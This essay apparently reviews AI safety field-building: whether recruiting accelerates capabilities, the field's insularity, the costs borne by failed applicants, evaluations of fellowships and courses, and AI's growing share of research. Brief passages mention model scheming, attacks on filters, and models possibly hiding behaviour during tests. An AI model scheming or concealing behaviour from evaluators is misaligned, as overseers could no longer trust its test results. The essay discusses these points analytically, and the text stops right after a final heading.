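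A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* extends this argument to research that doesn't directly improve products. Keeping today's models under control lets companies keep releasing stronger ones, but it may not teach anyone how to align a system much smarter than people. If so, safety researchers could help such a system get built sooner without making it safer.

None of this shows that recruiting does more harm than good. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* tries to show it by arguing that the companies' main output is faster progress and that none of them is on track to solve alignment. It always answers "No" to engineers who ask about working at one.

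Kidd replied that most MATS fellows would have worked in AI anyway. The typical fellow in 2023 was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% of fellows were undergraduates. MATS also paid much less than an industry internship and expected applicants to know the main safety arguments, partly to deter people who just wanted a career in AI. Kidd estimated that adding one typical fellow to safety work was worth adding 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, because many capabilities researchers work on things that hardly matter and safety has more easy problems left.

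A later comment, evidently from MATS, raises this to about 100 and says that eight former fellows work in safety for every one in capabilities. If that ratio is right, MATS does net harm only if the harm from one capabilities recruit outweighs the good from eight safety recruits.

Another commenter illustrates the point with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. But the ratio leaves out the time lost if the extra capabilities researchers make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

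Suppose dangerous AI is five years away, and progress towards it is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers. A training programme increases the number of safety researchers from 1,000 to 1,500 but also adds 500 capabilities researchers, which brings dangerous AI forward by about three months. The 1,500 safety researchers would still do about 7,100 person-years of work in the time left, compared with 5,000 without the programme. The total would fall to 5,000 only if the programme cut the five years to three years and four months.

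Five hundred ordinary engineers probably couldn't do that, but the founder of a successful AI company might. Kidd's reply doesn't really answer the critics, because it is about typical fellows and their main examples are founders. Supporters of recruiting often argue that a few exceptional people do most of the good, but such people could also do most of the harm.

Bergal replies that anyone who blames recruiting for the AI companies should also credit it with the wider movement to prevent catastrophe. She adds that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that new recruits will speed it up far less than early ones did. This is convincing about the next thousand fellows but less so about the past, because nobody knows how soon other people would have started similar companies. In an appendix to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, she also concedes that recruiting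 can give power to people who do damage. Her example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruism donor who was convicted of fraud.

People who join company safety teams often say that the company would fill the post anyway. In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, a commenter replying to Bailey, who had been considering Google DeepMind, argues that joining could make the team less likely to spot a misaligned model only if the next candidate would have been better at the job. The easier staff are to replace, the less harm each of them does, but also the less good, because if the next candidate would have been just as good, joining doesn't make the team more likely to spot a misaligned model either.

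Safety staff may also change what a company builds, by delaying a release or insisting on a safeguard. Examples of this would weaken the critics' case, especially if the staff succeeded despite objections from people who wanted to launch. The critics' case would be stronger if fellows joined capabilities teams more often than applicants who narrowly missed a place, or if safety teams' methods regularly reached products years before commercial engineers would have developed them.

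Whether recruiting does harm may depend on the programme. A commenter on Bergal's essay would judge a project by whether it mostly sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI, or to places where they help others understand what is happening. A fellowship inside an AI company would do worse on this test than a course for civil servants. 80,000 Hours similarly suggests that people who think most safety work is harmful could recruit for the parts they consider useful.

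### Whether the field thinks alike

MATS tried to avoid training people for capabilities work by recruiting those who already cared about catastrophic risk. In 2023 it advertised mainly by word of mouth and through safety courses, job boards, chat groups and forums. This probably helped, but it also favoured people who had read the same authors and knew each other.

In Bergal's 2023 survey, 60% of respondents listed something her team was funding among the four main influences on their careers, and 11% listed the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. The survey mostly covers influences from 2020 to 2022, and Bergal thinks more people now come to AI safety directly instead of through effective altruism. But funding is still concentrated, with her team alone giving away more than $150 million in 2025.

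*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors, traces how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. It identifies four ways the resulting community develops and spreads its ideas: careers advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A newcomer might get careers advice from one organisation, read forecasts that the same community produced, and then enter a competition that rewards work on the problems in those forecasts.

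Members of this community now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so their assumptions can influence public decisions. Ahmed argues, in an abstract for a talk at the technology policy centre Princeton CITP, that people need to understand how the community combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge before they can evaluate those claims. The study doesn't show that the claims are wrong, and it doesn't examine other communities in enough depth to show that AI safety is more uniform than, say, academic economics.

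Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives examples of what can go wrong. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to the subject ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods.

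Another group of researchers compares work on "scheming", where a model secretly pursues its own goals, with the study of language in apes 50 years ago, when hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. Most of the papers that claim to find scheming-like behaviour come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected powerful AI soon. They may be right, but a sceptic would be more likely to look for an ordinary explanation.

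In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro provide the most detailed evidence on what the field overlooks. They used language models to sort 69,290 abstracts from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of papers and overtook AI ethics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities.

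Definitions explain some of the gap. Silva and Oduro classified most research on social bias in language models as ethics. They also didn't count catastrophic risk, by itself, as harm to people, so a paper about preventing human extinction could be recorded as mentioning no harm to anyone. *What Is AI Safety?* discusses a simple definition under which any project that aims to reduce harm from AI belongs to the field. Many of the ethics papers would be safety papers under that definition.

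The papers' wording, which the models recorded separately from the category, provides more convincing evidence. Only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in safety terms. Several of the 254 found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave better, harmed speakers of African American English, but these papers still presented the harm as an ethics problem. An engineer who reads only safety papers could therefore build a filter without learning that such filters often fail for these users.

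Silva and Oduro conclude more broadly that whether the field calls a harm a catastrophe depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. They point out that most AI companies' safety frameworks have no threshold for racial discrimination. But someone who expects AI to kill everyone can consider racism a grave harm and still put extinction first. That priority would not excuse overlooking racial harm that safety measures themselves cause.

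The study also found that 72% of safety papers were about interpretability, attacks on models or alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, dealt with control, scheming, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risk. This could be a sign of herding, but the study left out forums and preprints. It also counted papers rather than recruits or grants, so it can't show that recruiting caused the pattern.

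Geography further limits who can enter the field. Many of the best-connected people live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, so someone in Lagos or Manila may need a visa to meet the people whose recommendations count. Kidd became interested in AI risk as a doctoral student in Australia, but he credits a workshop in Berkeley with introducing him to leading experts and funders. Remote projects and programmes that pay for travel help people who would otherwise miss such chances, though remote participants still make fewer friends in the field.

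The field's main defence is that insularity saves time. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. People who already know and trust each other can share results and start projects in days. Academic review is also an imperfect check, since overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to review papers.

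MATS also tries to stop fellows from simply adopting their mentors' opinions. Kidd describes mixing people from different research groups in shared housing and discussion groups, and telling them to "download but don't defer" when they learn how a mentor sees the problem. Several fellows changed mentors as their interests changed. These practices expose fellows more to disagreements within the field than to people who reject its assumptions.

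The field can change direction, as when Google DeepMind cut back some of its mechanistic interpretability work in 2025, although the subject was fashionable. More reversals like this would count against the charge of groupthink, as would studies in which outsiders repeated well-known safety experiments and got the same results. The charge would look much stronger if results held up less well when sceptics ran the experiments, or if funders regularly rejected good proposals that challenged their views. Comparing acceptance rates by country among applicants with similar research records would help to show whether selection or distance keeps people out.

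A narrow field may also misjudge the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that many voters worry about lost jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance, but people in AI safety have long feared that addressing these worries would push extinction risk off the agenda. It argues that the two sets of concerns overlap, since mass surveillance and job losses could be early steps towards people losing control over their future.

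### What unsuccessful applicants pay

When recruiting goes wrong, it often harms the recruits. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (2025) argues that careers organisations encourage people to take gambles that mostly fail, without telling them the odds. The problem is worst in mid-career. A student can try AI safety for a summer and lose little, but an engineer in her thirties may give up a good salary and stop donating to charity while she looks for work.

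In the post's basic model, quitting is worthwhile if applications per year × chance of success per application × value of the new job is greater than the yearly cost of being out of work. How long the applicant's savings last affects how much they can gain or lose, but not whether quitting is worthwhile.

Maya, a hypothetical engineer, earns $150,000 a year after tax, including what she gives to charity. She quits for six months and applies for 12 AI safety jobs, each with a 2% chance of success. If she gets one, it pays $100,000 after tax and lasts five years. If she doesn't, she needs another three months to find work at her old salary.

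Maya's chance of getting at least one job is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. The six months cost her $75,000. If she fails, she loses another $37,500, and if she succeeds, she earns $250,000 less over five years. Her expected cost is therefore about $158,000. To break even, she would have to value each year in the new job at about $147,000 beyond the salary.

The assumptions matter a great deal. Applications for similar jobs tend to succeed or fail together, so in the second row of the table, Maya's 12 applications count as only three independent chances. In the third row, she applies in the evenings and keeps her job until she has an offer.

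| What Maya does | Chance of a job | Expected cost | Value needed per year in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quits, 12 independent chances | 22% | $158,000 | $147,000 |
| Quits, 3 independent chances | 6% | $125,000 | $425,000 |
| Keeps her job while applying | 22% | $54,000 | $50,000 |

Maya also has to consider who would have got the job without her. If the runner-up would have done 80% as much good, only a fifth of the good Maya does depends on her taking the job. If she counts only that fifth, her work would have to be worth five times the amounts in the last column, or about $735,000 a year in the first case.

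This gap between what applicants gain and what they add can draw in far too many people. In one version of the post's model, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants, but people have reason to keep applying until there are more than 178,000. The field loses $18,000 a year in impact when an attempt fails, so an extra applicant helps only if she adds at least that much, while another try costs her only about $690.

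Those figures depend on how talent is distributed. A huge pool is worthwhile only if a few applicants are vastly better than the rest, and the post leaves open whether they are. The post also assumes that employers always pick the best candidates, but MATS's own data suggest that employers can't predict performance very well. When employers choose badly, a larger pool is worth less than the model implies.

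Supporters of recruiting can reply that safety work is worth far more than what Maya gives up. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a student's estimate from 2026, values one safety researcher's work at about $5 million a year in donations. If Maya values a donated dollar as much as one of her own, her gamble looks good in all three rows, even if the runner-up would have done 80% as much good. If her work is worth only $100,000 a year, she should apply only while she keeps her current job. The estimate depends on how much one more researcher reduces the risk of catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

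The post advises people like Maya to donate instead, usually, unless they have strong evidence that they are exceptional. Donating the $75,000 she would have spent on time off would certainly pay for something. But if Anthropic's staff donate as much as some people expect, more money may do less good than another capable person. The post's other suggestions are more convincing. It says people should apply for a few jobs before they quit, and should treat a major funder's refusal to give them a career-change grant as a warning.

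On the shortage of jobs, Kidd replied that some fellows create them. By 2023, three fellows had started teams or organisations that were hiring, including Apollo. He also counted people who returned to universities or industry as successes if they did more safety-relevant work or learned skills that might get them hired later. That may be a fair way to judge the benefit to the field, but it doesn't account for what someone lost by giving up a career.

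Some people may be under pressure to take such gambles. A commenter on Bergal's essay had met dozens of people who seemed pushed towards AI regardless of their skills or interests, and asked why someone who had spent ten years feeding the homeless should switch. Another commenter replied that many talented people stay out of the field because they underestimate themselves. Kairos has tried to write decision emails that suit both groups, encouraging good applicants to try again and suggesting other options to people whose strengths lie elsewhere.

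Programmes could test this argument better by following everyone who applies, including those they reject, and publishing how many found work, how long it took and what they earned a year later. The argument would be weaker if a large share of people who quit their jobs succeeded in entering the field, or if those who failed soon returned to similar pay, and stronger if many spent long periods without work. The organisations that encourage people to apply don't bear the losses of those who fail, so they have little reason to collect these figures.

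A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* suggests that Coefficient Giving insure people it encourages to start field-building projects. Anyone who failed and couldn't find another decent job would receive $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years, for a total of at most $300,000. The commenter expects most people to find work within a few months, so the insurance should cost little. If it proved expensive, the funder would learn that it had been encouraging too many people.

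## Whether training programmes change what people do

People who argue for recruiting and people who argue against it both assume that training programmes change careers. Most people who finish the best-known technical fellowship go on to work in AI safety, but many were already heading there when they applied. None of the main programmes has published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, so estimates of how many AI safety careers the programmes add depend on the judgement of participants or people close to the programmes.

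### How many graduates stay in the field

In 2024 MATS surveyed former fellows from its first four rounds, the last of which took place in summer 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% worked on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. Independent research can be an insecure way to make a living. One respondent had tried short-term grants but found them too stressful, and had been applying for safety jobs for years.

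A response rate of 46% means there were about 157 former fellows, of whom 85 didn't answer. Of the 72 who did, 56 (78%) worked on alignment. If none of the other 85 worked on it, the true share was 36%. If half did, it was 63%, and if all did, it was 90%. People with good news are usually more willing to fill in such a survey, so the true share was probably below 78%.

Only one of the 72 (1.4%) worked on capabilities. MATS originally published 7%, or five people, but later removed two who hadn't finished the programme by the cut-off date and two who had answered months late. Including the two late answers would give 3 of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers this misleading because it would leave out other people who answered late.

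MATS also lists the three jobs. Two were at Anthropic in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, though one of these jobs also involved alignment. The third involved startups meant to improve safety, and could as easily count as safety work. The 85 people who didn't answer are again the bigger uncertainty, because someone who has left for a capabilities team has little reason to tell MATS.

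The newer figures look better. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that 80% of the fellows who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded organisations. MATS gives about the same figures in a recruitment post, along with a total of 446 fellows, but doesn't explain how it got the percentages. In 2024 MATS was looking up where each former fellow worked, mostly from public information. If the newer figures come from that search, they don't depend on who answers surveys. The 10% would be at most 45 people, and fewer organisations, because some founded one together.

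MATS surveyed 123 of its former fellows in the third quarter of 2025, but the survey adds little evidence. The unsigned write-up puts the share working at safety organisations at 50–80% or more, while its own table shows at least 83% in every round. The table also places all 18 respondents from one recent round at leading AI companies and 94% of them at safety organisations. Somebody probably miscoded the answers. The write-up warns that only keen and successful people tend to respond, and treats the results as an upper limit on what MATS achieves.

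### What would have happened anyway

Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 fellows go on to do safety work. The programme led five people into the work if 75 of them would have done it anyway, and 50 people if 30 would have. It can advertise 80% in both cases, and a selective programme has probably picked many people who would have succeeded without it.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) looked for evidence at 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and SPAR. None had published results with any comparison group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. Thomas-Walters is a professional evaluator who is new to AI safety and has no stake in the programmes. She thinks MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as the effect of its training.

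Her main evidence is that 30% of the fellows in the 2024 survey would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. This is plausible, but someone might also work unpaid for three months because a good mentor is very hard to find elsewhere, in which case the programme matters a lot to them.

The fellows' own accounts are more favourable. In the same survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. That figure combines the two answers, so it doesn't show how many fellows were fairly sure. Nor does a publication show that someone changed career, especially when the most common kind was a post on LessWrong. Marius Hobbhahn is certain that Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS. The founder of another organisation, Timaeus, thinks similar research would have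 happened anyway, but more than a year later.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that adding people who would never have entered is a secondary aim. If 100 fellows each start six months earlier, the field gains 50 person-years, as much as from five extra people who each work for ten years. But the survey gives only modest support for a speed-up of that size. 10% of former fellows said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

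Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey asked people what had led them to the field. Over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice. 80,000 Hours, itself one of the most common answers, cites this as evidence that field-building works. But *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that these projects were among people's top four influences, which doesn't mean that they were decisive.

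The survey also has no information about people who joined a student group and then chose another career, such as banking. If everyone who studies computer science at a university joins its AI safety group, every safety researcher who studied there will have been a member, even if the group persuades nobody. The survey has very little information about courses and fellowships. Only six of the 329 respondents named MATS, and five named the online course that became BlueDot's. Both were small and new in the period the survey mostly covers, so the low counts are only weak evidence against them.

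### BlueDot's thousand careers

80,000 Hours' estimate that BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers assumes a 10% effect on each of nearly 1,000 people. BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, which gives some idea of whether 10% is reasonable, follows 342 people who received a place on one early course. When they applied, 18 were working on AI safety. Two years later, 123 (36%) were, according to a survey and a search of their online profiles.

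Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot credits the course with speeding them up, but not with their choice of career. The other 20 had other plans or none, and BlueDot thinks most of them wouldn't be in the field without the course. If "most" means between 11 and 20 people, the course caused 9–16% of the 123 careers, which is close to what 80,000 Hours assumes.

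That agreement is encouraging, but both figures could be wrong. ChatGPT came out during those two years and drew many people into AI safety who had never taken a course, and it might have drawn in some of the 20 too. BlueDot also kept poor attendance records in 2022, so some of the 342 may hardly have taken part. On the other hand, applicants have a reason to exaggerate their interest in AI safety. Some of the 85 may have had only a vague idea of working in the field until the course made it look possible.

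The 1,000 careers seem too many for a field that McAleese counted at 1,100 FTEs, probably because BlueDot counts more kinds of job. BlueDot Impact's *About us* says that its courses cover governance and biosecurity as well as AI safety, and that more than 10,000 people have taken one. An employer profile for BlueDot says hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. McAleese counted about 120 technical safety staff at those three, so either many graduates do work that he leaves out or his count is much too low.

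Growth also explains some of the gap. If the field had 1,300 to 1,900 FTEs in late 2025 and grew by 25% over the following year, it would then have about 1,600 to 2,400, and BlueDot's graduates could make up 40–60% of the field. This is possible because the courses are free and many people take one before moving on to something else. But the more people in the field have taken a course, the less likely it is that the course explains why any one of them works in the field.

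BlueDot also advertises on its website that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. A quarter of 10,000 people would be 2,500, far more than the 1,000 that 80,000 Hours reports. BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the percentage covers, so the figure may include jobs outside AI safety or describe only one recent group.

### ARENA and AI Safety Camp

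ARENA evaluated its eighth bootcamp, which 571 people applied to and 26 finished in June 2026. Participants rated their own skills on a ten-point scale before and after. The average rating rose from 3.7 to 6.4 for mechanistic interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it), and from 3.7 to 7.3 for testing language models. Participants guessed that learning the material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks, compared with five on the course. If they are right, the course saved the group more than two years of study in total, though one participant said they wouldn't have learned the material at all without the structure.

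By the last day of the course, six of ARENA's 26 participants (23%) had full-time safety jobs starting within four months. ARENA discloses in its report that all six had received their offers before the course began, so the course did not lead to those jobs. Another six were being considered for jobs, two of them as a direct result of spending five weeks in a building full of safety organisations. ARENA would have to follow up in a year or two to find out whether the other participants found work.

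The most careful published estimate of how a programme affects careers is for AI Safety Camp. The camp's organisers commissioned it from Arb Research, whose two directors had attended the camp. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin surveyed all former participants and got 24 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Four of the 24 said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. That is 17% of those who replied, but 1.6% of all 249 participants if the camp was pivotal for nobody else.

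Because so few people replied, Holton and Yagudin also looked up 101 participants from three earlier camps. They found 21 who had first published on AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. They then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. Their final estimate is that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have, and they give this range a 70% chance of being right.

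Holton had expected to find almost nobody, which makes his conclusion more persuasive. But although the eight people's careers changed after the camp, their publication records can't show that the camp was the reason. The method would also miss any participant who went into policy or engineering and never published, and any experienced machine learning researcher whom the camp had persuaded to switch to safety.

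### What a career costs

Dividing a programme's cost by the number of careers it adds gives a rough cost per added career. BlueDot's 2022 course cost about £440 per student, or £150,000 in total. Holton and Yagudin assumed that AI Safety Camp would spend $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. MATS has published no comparable estimate, so the table uses two hypothetical effects, 5% and 50%, for a round of 120 fellows. The MATS cost in the table includes only stipends and computing for 12 weeks, plus six more months of stipends for 90 fellows.

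| Programme | Cost | Careers added | Cost per career |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 course | £150,000 | 11 to 20 | £7,500 to £14,000 |
| AI Safety Camp, one year | $60,000 to $300,000 | 5 to 10 | $6,000 to $60,000 |
| MATS, if 5% wouldn't have entered | $7.4 million | 6 | $1.2 million |
| MATS, if 50% wouldn't have entered | $7.4 million | 60 | $120,000 |

The cheap programmes aren't necessarily better value. Someone who has just finished a BlueDot course usually needs more training, which somebody else pays for, while a MATS fellow has spent months doing research that may be useful in itself. Adding up the programmes' results can also count the same person more than once. If someone took a BlueDot course, then a camp, then MATS, and would have given up had any one of them been missing, all three can truthfully claim to have added a career, even though the field gained only one person.

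A lot of money now depends on such estimates. For example, Kairos (2026), which also runs SPAR, announced that Coefficient Giving had granted it $50 million over two years. Kairos had recently found about 80 people who took full-time safety jobs after its programmes. An AI agent searched for them online, and staff then checked each one. Kairos believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of the 80, partly because many had attended no other programme. To be as cost-effective as AI Safety Camp, even at the camp's highest cost per career, the new grant would have to add more than 800 careers.

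Counting careers treats a brilliant researcher and a mediocre one as equal. A 2023 model from the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* tries to avoid this by counting quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at the height of their productivity. The scientist works on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the model calculates

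QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 60 years.

The term s converts the participant's likely job into a number of research scientists, and a is the participant's ability relative to the average researcher's. The other terms can change over a career: h is the share of full-time hours spent on research, r is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity, d is a discount for work done later, and k is the chance that the person is still working in AI. The programme's benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

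The Center for AI Safety illustrates this with an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, so s is 0.02. They start research in two years and retire 58 years after that, and every other term is 1. The expected total is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student, or 11.6 for all ten. Without the programme, they would all have worked on topics with no relevance to safety, so r and the total would be zero. The programme's benefit is therefore the full 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

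The figure of 58 assumes that none of the students would have gone into safety research anyway, which an evaluation should test. If half of them would have, the figure falls to 29. The discount for time has an even larger effect. The model treats research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today, because early work can shape a young field. Applying that discount to the imaginary programme reduces 58 to about 2.9, since the students do nearly all of their work many years later.

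For real programmes, the model estimates 340 QARYs per million dollars for student research stipends, 140 for a group at a top university, 19 for an online course that the Center for AI Safety used to run, and 4.7 for a fellowship for school students. By the same measure, paying a very talented scientist to work on safety for a year scores 170. The center describes its inputs as first-pass guesses, and some results are strange. In a companion article, it credits a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference with 150 QARYs, nearly twice as many as the scientist's year of work, which costs $500,000. The model also assigns no value to people who go into politics or government. It is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for choosing between programmes.

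### Comparing people on either side of the line

Programmes could measure their effect much better by following the applicants they narrowly reject. Thomas-Walters proposes doing this with a method called regression discontinuity, which economists have used to study research grants and startup programmes. Suppose a fellowship admits everyone who scores at least 70. Eighteen months later, an evaluator looks up all the applicants and finds that 50% of those who scored 69 work in AI safety, compared with 65% of those who scored 70. The two groups were almost equally good when they applied, so the 15-point difference is probably due to the fellowship.

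Trying this on past applicants would take little time. BlueDot received 450 applications for its 2022 course and made 342 offers, so it turned away 108 people. Looking them all up online, at 15 minutes each, would take less than a working week. If a third of them also work in AI safety today, the course probably did little to bring people into the field. If only 5% do, it may have done a lot, although some of the difference would come from BlueDot having rejected the weakest applicants.

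MATS is harder to study this way because each stream ranks its own applicants and there is no shared pass mark. The closest equivalent is to compare the last person who got an offer in each stream with the first who didn't. The 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list are a useful first sample but too few for a firm answer. Thomas-Walters recommends combining data from several programmes.

A lottery would be even more reliable. A programme would admit its clear favourites, reject those who clearly fall short, and choose at random among the rest. Any later difference between the lottery's winners and losers would be due to the programme or to chance. The lottery would need about 90 winners and 90 losers to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who work in safety, and about 385 of each to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%.

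SPAR may be the best place to start with a randomised trial, since it received 6,000 applications for its latest round and expects to accept well over 500 people. If it randomly assigned 200 places among 400 borderline applicants, it would probably be able to detect whether the programme raised the share who enter the field from 10% to 20%. Kairos now thinks its most promising participants start doing useful work within five to nine months, so results might not take very long.

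A commenter on Thomas-Walters's article suggested that MATS should choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that there may be only a few years left before AGI, and that giving the most important mentors slightly worse fellows could be very harmful. This is a good argument against choosing top candidates at random, but it is much weaker for borderline ones, because MATS's own analysis found that applications predict later performance poorly. Choosing at random among nearly equal applicants would do little harm, and MATS would learn whether its 12 weeks change what those people do.

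Kidd also pointed out that Coefficient Giving has studied the impact of MATS in detail but has never published the results. Several commenters want it to publish them, so that applicants and other donors can judge for themselves. One was wary of even the near-miss test, because a programme could run it privately and publish the result only if it was flattering. Announcing the test in advance and giving the data to an outsider would prevent that. Programmes would also need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their scores for research.

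Even a well-run test could mislead. Applicants rejected by MATS may go to Astra or LASR Labs instead, so the comparison would measure how much better MATS is than the alternatives. Finding no difference could mean that fellowships are useless or that they are all equally good. Rejection may also discourage people who would have kept going if they had never applied, which would make the programme look better than it is. And the results would apply only to borderline applicants. The strongest fellows may need the programme less, or get much more out of it.

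The date when winners and losers are compared also matters. If winners are well ahead after a year but level with losers after three, the programme mainly speeds people up, as Kidd says it is meant to. If the gap lasts, the programme adds people to the field.

The hardest thing to measure is whether a person who gets a job takes it from someone else who would have been hired. Suppose there are 100 junior posts and 300 people who could do them equally well. A fellowship might help its graduates win most of the posts, and a study that allocated fellowship places by lottery would find a large effect, but the field would still have 100 junior researchers. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to ask employers whom they would have hired otherwise, and whether that person would have been as good. According to Thomas-Walters, 80,000 Hours has come closest by identifying 15 people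 it helped to place whom the employer hadn't otherwise been considering.

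## How AI that does research changes the number of people needed

Training people for research posts is worth less if AI systems will soon do that work, and they already do part of it at the leading AI companies. The safety field may therefore need fewer people, people with different skills, or more people to direct AI systems and check their work.

### How much research AI does now

Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of two and a half people working at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data.

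The estimate is very uncertain. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

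Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish at Google DeepMind. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Anthropic may be further ahead, or benchmark scores may be improving faster than research is. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that by late November, DeepMind's agents also controlled part of its computing budget and used it to run their own experiments for the next Gemini model.

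METR also measures how long a task AI can finish alone. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. This figure was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons would reach a working month around September 2027 and a working year in autumn 2028.

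These dates don't depend much on the exact task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible error in the times humans take to do the tasks could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but would shift the dates by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The trend may still be a poor guide to ordinary research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with the companies' internal data to estimate the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolation gives nearly 27 hours, while his ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI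 and nine at Google. Real work may include tasks that nobody could finish, which would make agents look worse than they are. Even so, a manager who has to check every result because half of them fail saves much less time than the 27-hour figure suggests.

### Whether AI can do safety research

METR asked models to design new evaluations, which is a large part of METR's own work. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

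AI does better when a person shares the work. In ErnestScribbler's check of METR's data, a small piece of safety research, AI wrote practically all the code, the author and the AI came up with the analysis together, and the author wrote the article. The human contribution was mostly judgement and explanation.

Companies train models largely by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found that progress has recently sped up mainly in programming and mathematics. A computer can also check the results of some safety research, such as by counting how often an attack gets past a filter. AI agents failed the three-day coding task in a 2025 trial, but the best models now complete tasks of about that length half the time. However, researchers have no automatic way to check whether a model that behaved well in a test was hiding something.

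If AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, the safety field needs more people to keep up. For example, if capabilities research became twice as fast and safety research one and a half times as fast, the safety field would have to grow by a third to keep the same ratio of safety to capabilities progress.

### What employers expected

In late 2025, employers told MATS Research that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work. AI agents were already building whole software features at some AI companies. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents because they noticed badly designed code and had it corrected. Juniors often accepted such code, and somebody had to rewrite it later. Employers therefore expected to place more value on judgement about what to study and on the ability to direct AI systems and check their work.

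OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to release a system.

The fall in junior jobs is harder to see. AI safety vacancies on LinkedIn are rising, but the count doesn't separate junior posts from senior ones. Employers have become choosier, but the shortage of supervisors alone could explain that. Training programmes have not changed much either. Most people who received offers from MATS in summer 2026 had chosen its empirical track, which trains people for the kind of work that employers expect AI to take over.

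### When experiments become ten times cheaper

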